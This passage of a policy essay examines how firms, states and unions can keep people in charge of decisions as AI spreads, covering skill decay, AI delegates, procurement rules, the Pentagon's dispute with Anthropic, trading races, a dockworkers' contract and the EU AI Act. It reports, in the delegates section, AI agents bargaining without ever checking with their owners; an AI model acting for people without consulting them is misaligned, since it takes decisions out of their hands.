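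In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux says the think tank is developing "agency audits", which governments and companies could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. A firm can sustain all this alone, but measurement doesn't restrain anything by itself, since a board can watch its override rate fall to zero and carry on. The figures mainly help a board see when its approval desk has become a formality, and help outsiders check whether the firm is keeping its promises.

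### Practice as insurance

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could put people back in charge. Putting people back in charge is possible only if some of them still know how to do the work. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who used AI for 12 weeks. When they went back to working without AI, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 21% lower.

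Park and colleagues built a model of this kind of loss. Human capability, H, runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning. People learn at rate α from the work they still do, and faster if they already know something. The small constant ε lets them start again from nothing. The second term is forgetting, which occurs at rate β and increases with the share of work they delegate. They delegate more when AI is better at the work than they are, and when their colleagues delegate too. The table shows the level at which people's capability settled in simulations where AI's capability was 0.9 on the same scale.

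| Work that people must do without AI | Capability they keep |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| One day in ten | 0.22 |
| One day in five | 0.31 |
| Three days in ten | 0.42 |
| Two days in five | 0.53 |

These figures come from simulated workers, not a workplace trial. Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single observation. They also treat the model's most dramatic prediction, that human capability collapses once AI passes about 0.85, as a hypothesis. Even if the model is right, people who work without AI one day in five keep less than a third of full capability, though that is nearly twice what they would keep with no AI-free days. Getting above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience, takes two AI-free days in five.

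Park and colleagues estimate that productivity falls by about 20% on AI-free days, or 4% overall if one day in five is AI-free. Larkfield's clerks earn £200,000 a year between them, so a 4% loss costs the firm £8,000 a year. Suppose a week-long software failure would cost Larkfield £100,000 if the clerks had forgotten how to price a job, but £20,000 if they remembered. The AI-free days would then save more than they cost if such a failure happened more than once in ten years.

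The 20% is probably too low where software is much faster than people. If a clerk gets through only a third as many quotes by hand, the same practice costs about £27,000 a year, which is justified only if the software fails at least once every three years. Practice therefore costs more as software gets faster, and is harder to justify when the software rarely fails.

Competition itself may lead some firms to keep their staff in practice at work they usually leave to software. If most hauliers rent the same pricing software and it fails, the few that can still price jobs by hand can charge a great deal that week. This advantage grows as fewer rivals keep their staff in practice. A firm that can manage without its software vendor for a month can also more easily refuse a price rise.

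States have a stronger reason than firms to practise working without automated systems, because an enemy can cause a failure and choose when it happens. Armies already train to fight with damaged systems, and the US aviation regulator recommends that pilots do more manual flying. A benefits office could run some days by hand for the same reason. Practice preserves skill but not authority. A clerk who prices jobs by hand on Fridays gains no say over the contracts the system prices on Thursdays, although the board could return that work to her because she still knows how to do it.

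### AI delegates

Practice won't make a clerk as fast as software, but AI delegates are meant to keep human values competitive even if human labour isn't, because people don't have to do the work themselves to get what they want. A retired driver doesn't need to know how to trade shares as long as whoever manages her pension does it well and on her behalf. If her AI delegate is as capable as anyone else's, it can copy any strategy that works for the others and differ only in what it does with the proceeds.

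This approach fails when the person's values rule out a winning strategy. A delegate that won't lie does worse than one that will, wherever lying gives an advantage. A delegate that has to keep a person housed and fed can't reinvest everything it earns. Stopping to ask her before each move also slows the delegate down, so if it works at machine speed, it takes decisions away from her.

The AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, thinks delegates would solve most of the problem if everybody had a good one early enough. They could invest people's savings competitively, and warn shareholders or voters who were about to lose control of a company or a government. Greenblatt also favours two other measures. One is to make AI companies let outsiders retrain their models, so that many firms compete to offer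 versions loyal to the user. This would need a law or a strong norm. The other is to raise public awareness, so that people negotiate while they still have power.

Greenblatt gives most other remedies a lower priority. To Greenblatt, redistributing wealth and protecting democracy seem good but less effective uses of effort now, and AI delegates could later do the research on aligning whole societies. Greenblatt is also sceptical of working on tools that make people and AI more productive together, partly because businesses already have huge incentives to build them. Because of those incentives, the objection from competition hardly applies to such tools, but they also may not need much help from people worried about disempowerment. Greenblatt wrote the assessment in about an hour and a half, and considers misaligned AI a more important risk.

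One commenter on the post objected to the timing. While AI is weak enough for its users' skill to matter, the commenter argued, corporate lawyers and government departments will use it better than a tired worker can. By the time AI is strong enough that skill no longer matters, the worker will have lost the job and have little left to bargain with. Another commenter answered that powerful groups also fight each other, so the world might be more stable and less corrupt if many of them have strong AI. A co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, a set of essays on the same problem, liked the idea of delegates but defended tools that keep people productive, arguing that people who enter the period of fastest change with more power are better placed to come through it.

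Jan Kulveit objects that firms and states will have delegates too. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit points out that a company today can't be cleverer than the best people working for it, so an individual can sometimes outwit it. A company that can buy far more computing power than any citizen doesn't have that limit. Its AI systems can also share plans and information easily, whereas millions of personal delegates would work for people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that delegates help a little, but people also need something like a state committed to empowering them.

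#### What happens when delegates are unequal

Early experiments support Kulveit's worry. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let versions of Claude buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two runs it randomly gave some people its smallest model and others its most capable one at the time. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Telling Claude to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

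The people with weaker delegates didn't notice. They rated their deals as fair as other people rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed run and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The delegates never checked with their owners during the bargaining, and one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already had.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more. Larkfield's entire profit is only 2% of its turnover. If it bought £20 million of fuel and haulage a year through a delegate weaker than its suppliers', it would lose £400,000, which is more than the approval desk costs. Weaker delegates can also waste gains that the two sides could have shared. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that the best class of models achieved 98.9%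 of the possible gains from trade and the weakest class 91.0%.

A haulier under competitive pressure will therefore want a strong delegate. This makes delegates easy for a single firm to sustain, but it also means people with more money will usually be better represented.

Some writers expect everyone to gain so much that falling behind others won't matter. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, and Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, describe a future in which AI makes agreements much easier to find, negotiate and enforce. Ammann argues that groups that cooperate well could then outcompete others, so honesty and respect would be an advantage. Ammann accepts that the gains would be proportional to what people start with. But if Alice starts with two units and Bob with one, and both double every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year before.

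The example works only if Alice's and Bob's wealth grows at the same rate and both can afford what they need. If Alice's better delegate earned her two percentage points more a year, Bob's share of their combined wealth would fall from a third to a fifth in about 35 years. And if they were bidding for the same land, Alice could outbid Bob even though he is richer than he used to be.

A state could reduce the inequality by paying for a good basic delegate for every citizen. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists baseline services among the remedies others have proposed, along with credentials that would let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. It argues that the problem is unlikely to be easy to solve, but that agents could do a lot to reduce the power online platforms have over their users. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA,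 Obadia (2026) envisions AI agents as people's faithful representatives.

Public delegates would cost taxpayers money but wouldn't slow any domestic firm, so one state could provide them without waiting for others. Keeping them loyal to citizens would be harder. Citizens would sometimes need these delegates to argue against the government that pays for them, for instance over a disability benefit, and that government could quietly require them to put its rules first.

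### Conditional promises and leading by example

A firm can also try to get its rivals to hold back by promising to cut automation only if they all do. In the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm that cuts automation from 65% to 35% alone loses 4.5% of its wage bill. The conditional promise costs it nothing if any of its six rivals refuses. If five rivals have made the same promise, the sixth can no longer refuse to cut and still benefit from the others' restraint. It has to choose between a sector at 65% and a sector at 35%, and joining earns it 4.5%.

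The promise has to be binding, and somebody has to check that firms keep it, since each would still gain by going back to 65%. Competition authorities might also regard the arrangement as a cartel. With thousands of hauliers, at least one would almost certainly refuse, so a promise to act only if everyone does would almost certainly never take effect. Conditional promises suit a handful of AI companies or large states much better.

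An unconditional promise can also weaken the negotiating position of whoever makes it. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) considers a country that cuts its pollution unilaterally, which leaves it with less to offer in exchange for other countries' cuts. Total emissions then fall by less than the country's own cut, or even rise.

Going first can work better in an assurance game, where each firm would gladly stop if the other did. If both say "we will if you will", they may wait for each other indefinitely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm can end the race by stopping first if the other is likely enough to follow and notices soon enough. Going first can also help when rivals don't know whether a limit is affordable. If Larkfield kept its approval desk and made a profit for ten years, other hauliers would have evidence that a firm can afford one, which a promise could not give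 them.

Economists have tested leading by example in public-goods games. Each player receives some money and can keep it or pay it into a common pot. In a group of four, for instance, every pound in the pot might pay 40p to each player. The contributor loses 60p, but the group gains 60p overall. In the version with a leader, one player contributes first, and the others see how much before they decide.

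*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled data on 369 groups from 14 studies. Groups with a leader contributed more than groups without one, and the effect lasted. But followers gave less than their leaders did, so the leaders earned less, which researchers call the "leader's curse". With the payoffs above, a leader who puts in a pound breaks even only if the other three respond by adding £1.50 between them.

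In laboratory experiments by Gürerk and co-authors, giving leaders the power to reward or punish raised contributions more than leading by example did, and combining that power with a good example did not raise them further. If firms behave similarly, a haulier that sets an example will achieve less than a customer who can withhold a contract.

Leading is also easier in the laboratory than in the freight market. A player who earns less than the others stays in the game, while Larkfield may shrink or close. The pot pays every player, so followers have a reason to be grateful, but a rival haulier gains nothing when Larkfield's drivers can talk to a human manager. Larkfield's example is more likely to influence the rivals' drivers, who might ask for the same thing.

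### Ownership that protects a limit

A company's promise to keep people in charge lasts only as long as its owners are willing to honour it. Some companies have owners who are hard to replace. For example, foundations control the Danish companies Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, so an investor who wants faster profits can't buy enough votes to change the board.

Larkfield's owner could give one special share to a trust run for the drivers, with a rule that the board can't close the approval desk without the trust's consent. This would protect the desk from impatient shareholders, a pessimistic consultant and the next owner. It wouldn't protect Larkfield from bankruptcy, and might make bankruptcy more likely. If lenders disliked the rule and charged one percentage point more on £10 million of debt, Larkfield would pay an extra £100,000 a year, a third more than the desk costs. The trust could reduce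 the risk of bankruptcy by agreeing in advance that the board may close the desk after, say, two years of losses.

Protecting managers from shareholders isn't enough if the managers themselves want to drop the limit. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, even though it was a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit, and had a trust with the power to appoint directors. A veto is more useful when held by people who would be harmed by the change, such as Larkfield's drivers.

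States can entrench limits in a similar way. A constitution could require a two-thirds vote in parliament before software may replace judges, which would stop a government from replacing them in one bad budget year. The rule would also make a mistaken limit hard to correct, so it makes more sense for courts than for air defence.

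## Government purchasing rules

A government can make limits on delegation to AI affordable for private firms without requiring them by law. It can buy only from suppliers that keep people in charge, and pay the higher price that results. The objection's second premise, that whoever adopts a limit bears a cost its rivals escape, then no longer holds for the government's own contracts.

Suppose a public hospital wants a haulier for a year's deliveries. The work costs any haulier £3.92 million, and each bidder adds £80,000 for profit. Larkfield Freight's rival, whose software signs contracts by itself, bids £4 million. Larkfield also has to cover the cost of its approval desk. The job would make up a tenth of its turnover, so it adds a tenth of that cost, £30,000, to its bid. It bids £4.03 million and loses. To match the rival, Larkfield would have to give up more than a third of its profit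 on the job.

Now suppose the hospital requires every bidder to have a person approve the prices, subcontractors and drivers' hours on this contract. The rival then needs clerks too, which raises its bid to at least £4.03 million. The hospital pays £30,000 more, or 0.75%, and Larkfield no longer loses the contract because of its desk. Larkfield may have an advantage, because its clerks already know the work. The hospital could pay still more if the rule deters some hauliers from bidding.

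The other £270,000 a year that the desk costs still falls on Larkfield's work for supermarkets and factories, where the rival can undercut it as before.

### When a supplier runs two operations

If the rival wins the hospital's contract, it can keep people in charge of all its work or only of the hospital's. Suppose approving everything would cost it £300,000 a year, as it does Larkfield, and running two separate systems would cost £50,000. If g is the public share of its sales, extending approval to private customers makes sense when

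£300,000 × (1 − g) < £50,000

which requires more than five-sixths of its sales to be public. A haulier with one hospital contract would run two systems.

A software developer that builds an approval screen for the government can include it in every copy at almost no cost, but private customers can leave it switched off. Purchasing rules can therefore make tools for human control widely available more easily than they can get private customers to use them.

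The hospital could forbid the split by requiring human approval across a bidder's whole business. But the rival would then have to spend £270,000 on its private work to win a contract that earns it £80,000, so it wouldn't bid. Only a buyer that accounts for a large part of its suppliers' sales can make such a demand.

Governments are large customers in some industries. Public purchasing averages about 13% of GDP in OECD countries, and US federal contracts come to roughly $750 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. Governments matter much less as customers for AI. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth at most $200 million. If it had spent all $800 million within a year, the total would have equalled about 6% of the 2025 revenue of OpenAI alone.

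A rule about how suppliers use AI could therefore reach much more of the economy than a rule about the AI that governments buy. The American rules mostly cover the AI that the government buys.

### The American memoranda

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued one memorandum on how federal agencies use AI and another on how they buy it. Neither was mainly about restricting AI. In the White House (2025) announcement, a senior official blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes for slow adoption. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to remove barriers to AI but also set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. An agency that can't adequately reduce the risks of such a use must stop it. Guidance on purchasing was to bring contracts into line with the memorandum.

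A use of AI can be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects someone, such as whether to hire them. The National Law Review lists safeguards including testing, training for the people who oversee the system, a way for them to intervene, and appeals for anyone affected. AI in national security systems is exempt.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed compliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and retired or pulled back four others. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements, and the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled one. The Department of Homeland Security, whose agents use an app to identify people from photographs,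 had published no update. No competitor was threatening any of these agencies, so limits can evidently weaken just because they are inconvenient.

In August 2026, the federal personnel office distinguished real from nominal approval. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, an official who independently reviews an applicant's record can use an AI summary without making the use high-impact. If officials merely ratify the output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact and apply the safeguards. By this standard, a Larkfield clerk who approves each quote in four seconds is only ratifying them. But agencies classify their own practices, so an agency whose officials only skim the records has a reason to report that they review them independently.

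The strongest rule on what suppliers must provide took effect on 19 October. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, now requires large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to come with "commercially reasonable means" for people to oversee and intervene in their work. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that systems that work in several steps must also make a summary of the recorded steps available. The rule lets officials check a system but doesn't require them to.

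The clause also generally doesn't apply to AI that contractors use internally, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains. A haulier carrying government freight could let software hire its drivers and set their hours without breaching the clause. The hospital's rule in the example would go much further than the clause does.

In March 2025, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for AI contracts. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Each buyer decides whether to use the clauses, so a supplier that dislikes them can look for a buyer that doesn't use them.

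### Evidence from buildings, cleaning and hiring

Public purchasing has sometimes changed private practice. A 2014 study by Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found that after Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard called LEED, private developers in those cities adopted the standard more often and more local building professionals trained in it. In Sweden, Sofia Lundberg and colleagues found that environmental requirements in public cleaning contracts had at best a weak effect on suppliers.

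Approving freight contracts is probably more like cleaning than like designing green buildings. Once a city's architects know how to design a green building, private clients can use that knowledge cheaply, but Larkfield's rival would have to pay its clerks again for every private quote.

American hiring rules are more encouraging. From 1965, a presidential order required larger federal contractors to take active steps against racial discrimination across their workforces, so they could not run a separate, compliant operation just for government work. Conrad Miller found in 2017 that the black share of employees at a workplace rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points within five years of the rules first applying. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace stopped being covered, partly, Miller argues, because employers had learned better ways to screen applicants. A haulier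 might likewise keep its approval desk after a public contract ended if the desk had proved useful, but Miller's result gives little reason to expect it to keep a desk that only cost money.

A president can revoke a purchasing rule made by an earlier president. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after it had been in force for almost 60 years.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

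A large buyer can also use its purchasing power to remove limits. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a largely undisputed account of how the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to do this to Anthropic.

The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

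In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.

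Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

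Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed in early March.

The government argued that commanders, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Its lawyers also said the department couldn't trust Anthropic not to secretly alter a model before delivering it. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

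OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected the same two concerns, although OpenAI accepted the wording on lawful use. In an internal memo that later became public, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

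#### Two courts, two statutes

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results on them. On 27 August, the Californian court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that one of the laws covered sabotage by an adversary and so didn't apply to Anthropic, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

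On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

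The department can therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from buying it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### A buyer that has rivals of its own

Anthropic kept its two limits and did not go bankrupt, but keeping them hurt its business. More than a hundred business customers contacted it to express doubts about working with it, and it told the court that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Of the ways a lone adopter can fail, this case is closest to irrelevance, because the limits stopped mattering to the Pentagon once it could use other companies' models.

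Hegseth's two threats would put pressure on any supplier that insists on limits, whether or not other vendors can do the same work. The buyer can replace the supplier if they can, and has a reason to compel it if they can't.

It is harder to say how far foreign competition explains the department's behaviour. An army that fears a rival has an obvious reason to refuse restrictions that the rival doesn't face. That could explain why it would change suppliers, but it doesn't explain well why the department tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' civilian business. On 4 March, after the formal designation, a senior defence official was still writing to Amodei that "we are very close here". Other parts of the government later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The Californian court concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court accepted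 that they had reasonable security concerns.

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term asks every AI company to drop its own limits, so a company that keeps them loses the contract. The hospital's rule has the opposite effect, because it makes every bidder keep people in charge and a careful haulier loses nothing by doing so. A term like the Pentagon's nearly spread to civilian agencies. A March 2026 draft of the General Services Administration's clause, quoted in Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, would have forbidden AI systems to refuse analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

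A hospital or benefits office can afford to pay 0.75% more for human approval because the extra expense won't expose it to defeat by a foreign rival. A defence ministry may think it can't, and the budget office's safeguards don't cover the AI in its national security systems. The Pentagon has a directive that calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but this offers little protection if the department changes its mind, because it can rewrite the directive. Anthropic's two limits would have been more secure if Congress had made them law, because the Pentagon couldn't have escaped them by changing suppliers.

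## Laws, labour agreements and technical standards within one market

The hospital's purchasing rule protected only a tenth of Larkfield Freight's sales. A law that made every haulier in the country keep an approval desk would protect all its sales from domestic rivals, because none could undercut it by going without one. Limits on driving time already work this way. In Britain and the EU, a lorry driver may normally drive for up to nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half. A device in the cab records the hours, and drivers of foreign lorries must follow the same rules, so a haulier that lets its drivers rest loses little business to rivals that would prefer to skip the breaks.

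Limits on delegation are harder to enforce than limits on driving, because business can move to firms the rule doesn't cover, and covered firms can pay people to approve things without looking at them.

### Races that last a hundred-thousandth of a second

The objection from competition is about as strong in high-speed trading as it is anywhere. Suppose a share trades at £10.00, and a price change in a related fund makes it worth £10.01. Anyone still offering to sell at £10.00 is briefly asking a penny too little. Other traders send orders to buy, and the seller sends an order to cancel. The exchange processes messages one at a time as they arrive, so only the trader whose message arrives first succeeds. Economists call this latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public information by reacting to it first.

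*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races. Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade, so they show who won a race but not whether anyone lost. The study instead used 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange from 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

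A firm that reacts even a hundred-thousandth of a second later than its rivals will lose most of these races. If it also posts prices, faster firms will buy from it whenever those prices are out of date. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long as a typical race, so a firm that required human approval of each trade could not survive in this business.

The race also makes trading more expensive for everyone else. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that it works like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and that ending it would cut the share-trading costs they measure by 17%. Across the world's stock markets, the race is worth about $5 billion a year. In his slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, Budish describes the profits from the race as looking like a constant, however much firms spend on speed.

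In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015) proposed that exchanges collect orders and process them together in a single-price auction, for instance every tenth of a second. A trader who is 10 millionths of a second faster than the others would then benefit from that speed only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, all the traders who saw the news would be in the same auction and have to outbid each other.

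#### Exchanges that slowed down alone

In early 2019, all 13 American stock exchanges still traded continuously, as Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) noted in *Will the Market Fix the Market?* Their later version, *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024), explains why. Exchanges compete hard on trading fees, so they make their money by selling speed, for example through faster data feeds. An exchange that traded in batches would earn little from selling speed.

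A few exchanges tried slower trading anyway. IEX, which became an American exchange in 2016, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The delay gives IEX time to update the prices of some waiting orders before fast traders can reach them. IEX still operates, but it has handled only about 2 or 3% of American share trading. NYSE American, a small exchange in the New York Stock Exchange's group, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. Taiwan's exchange, which had traded in batches for decades, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

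A regulator could require batches everywhere, though no American regulator has tried. The rule would bind a dozen or so exchanges rather than thousands of traders, and the regulator could check compliance from the exchanges' own time records. The rule would also have to cover private trading venues, which handle nearly half of American share trading, or the race would move there. Foreign exchanges could still attract some of the business.

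Even a perfectly enforced rule of this kind would do little for human control, because a tenth of a second between auctions is still too short for a person to act. The rule would end a wasteful race between machines, but machines would still do the trading. For people to approve each order, the auctions would have to be minutes apart, and buyers and sellers would have to wait that long without knowing the price.

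Larkfield loses £100,000 a year to delay, partly on jobs that come up at night when nobody is at the desk. If the online exchange where customers post loads held all bids until nine the next day, a quote that a clerk approved at half past eight would do as well as one that software sent at two in the morning. Customers with urgent loads would need an exception. For other loads, this rule would lower the cost of human approval for every haulier without anyone having to inspect their offices.

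### The dockworkers' contract

In October 2024, a three-day strike closed the container ports on the US East and Gulf coasts. Automation was the most contentious issue. In February 2025, nearly 99% of the union members who voted approved a new contract that raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years (Fortune, 2025). The contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

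The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union, has a *Master Contract* with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and terminal operators. Until September 2030, the contract bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remote operation of the cranes that move containers between ship and shore. The cranes that stack containers in the yard can be run remotely, but a union member must control the movement of cargo when these cranes serve a ship or a lorry. A terminal serving both at once needs at least one operator per machine.

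For other new technology, an employer must notify the union and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If they don't agree, a joint national committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. So the union can delay new technology and bargain over how many people will work with it, but it can't veto everything.

The employers accepted these terms together because the terms would have been harder for any port to bear alone. If New York alone had banned remote cranes, shipping lines could have sent more containers to Norfolk or Savannah, but the contract covers container work in every port from Maine to Texas. American competition law also generally exempts agreements that employers reach through collective bargaining. Terminal operators might have been prosecuted as a cartel if they had agreed among themselves to limit automation, but they could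 agree to the same limit with a union.

The negotiators included terms to limit leakage, in which work moves outside the contract. Lorries carry containers on wheeled frames called chassis, which union mechanics repair. A shipping line covered by the contract can sell its chassis only to a buyer who promises to keep using those mechanics until September 2030 and to put the same promise in any resale contract. If a terminal operator moves dock work to another site in the port area, the union keeps that work.

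Either side can see whether somebody is sitting in a crane, and the union can demand an audit by a third party that both sides choose. A terminal that has broken the technology rules pays $10,000 a day, about the wages for 23 eight-hour shifts at $54 an hour, the top rate since October 2026. The fine would deter an operator from replacing a handful of workers, but a large terminal that automated most of its work could save more than that in a day. The union is also allowed to stop working for an operator that refuses to acknowledge a violation, which is a stronger deterrent.

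#### Cargo that can go elsewhere

The contract doesn't bind ports on the West Coast or in Canada and Mexico. The West Coast union has allowed automation since 2008, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have used it. Importers can change coasts, and many moved cargo east during West Coast labour talks in 2022 and 2023 to avoid a possible strike.

The amount of cargo that ports would lose over automation alone depends on how close the alternative routes are in cost. If the crewing rules added $50 to the cost of handling a container, one bound for Atlanta would stay, because bringing it overland from California would cost far more than $50 extra. One bound for Chicago might cost about the same by either route, so it could leave. The ports already collect royalties and similar charges under the contract of about $5.60 a ton on most container cargo. On a container holding 12 tons,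 that comes to $67, which is more than the rules might add.

The $50 may be too high. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If automated ports become more productive than conventional ones before 2030, the employers will have a stronger reason to resist the same terms in the next contract.

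Few workers could win a contract like this. The dockworkers can stop roughly half of the country's container imports. If Larkfield's drivers stopped their 300 lorries, customers would call another haulier. The contract also protects jobs more than human decision-making. A crane operator has no say in which ship the terminal serves first, and the clerks who draw up loading plans follow management's instructions, which may themselves have been written by software.

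Screenwriters won a different kind of limit after a 148-day strike in 2023. The Writers Guild of America and the studios agreed that material written by AI would not count as a writer's work or as source material, which protected writers' credits and pay. A studio couldn't require a writer to use AI, but a writer could choose to with the studio's consent. The agreement, which ran until May 2026, covered more than 350 production companies but not foreign producers or people who make videos for the internet. Violations were also harder to detect than a new crane at a port. Studios had to tell writers if material they handed over came from AI, but the guild had no simple way of finding out when one didn't. The agreement's great advantage was that writers who found AI useful had no reason to evade it, because it protected their choice.

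### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious law on human oversight of AI, though its main duties don't apply yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer or agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

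The Act guarantees that somebody could step in, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In that case, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

An Irish haulier that used software to rank job applicants would have to meet the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because the Act treats recruitment as high-risk. Those duties would not apply if the haulier used software to set its prices and choose its subcontractors. The Act would therefore give drivers applying for jobs more protection than small hauliers seeking contracts.

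#### Who is covered and who is not

The EU AI Act applies to foreign suppliers that sell AI systems in the EU, and to foreign users of AI systems if the systems' output is used there. According to the European Commission's *Recital 22*, this is meant to stop firms from avoiding the rules by hiring a contractor abroad. For example, an Irish haulier can't avoid them by paying a company in India to rank its job applicants.

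A firm covered by the Act can still lose business to foreign firms that use software to hire staff. Larkfield is British, so the Act wouldn't apply if it let software choose drivers for its depots in England. It could then compete with Irish hauliers for loads to Dublin without paying anyone to oversee its hiring. The Act covers AI output that crosses the border, but not goods or services that are cheaper because a foreign firm used AI at home.

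The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It also lets member states adopt laws that protect workers better than the Act does, and encourage collective agreements that do so. For example, Ireland could require human approval of every dismissal, and Irish dockworkers could bargain for further protections.

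For most high-risk systems, suppliers check their own compliance before selling. National authorities can investigate afterwards, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

#### Why the EU postponed the duties

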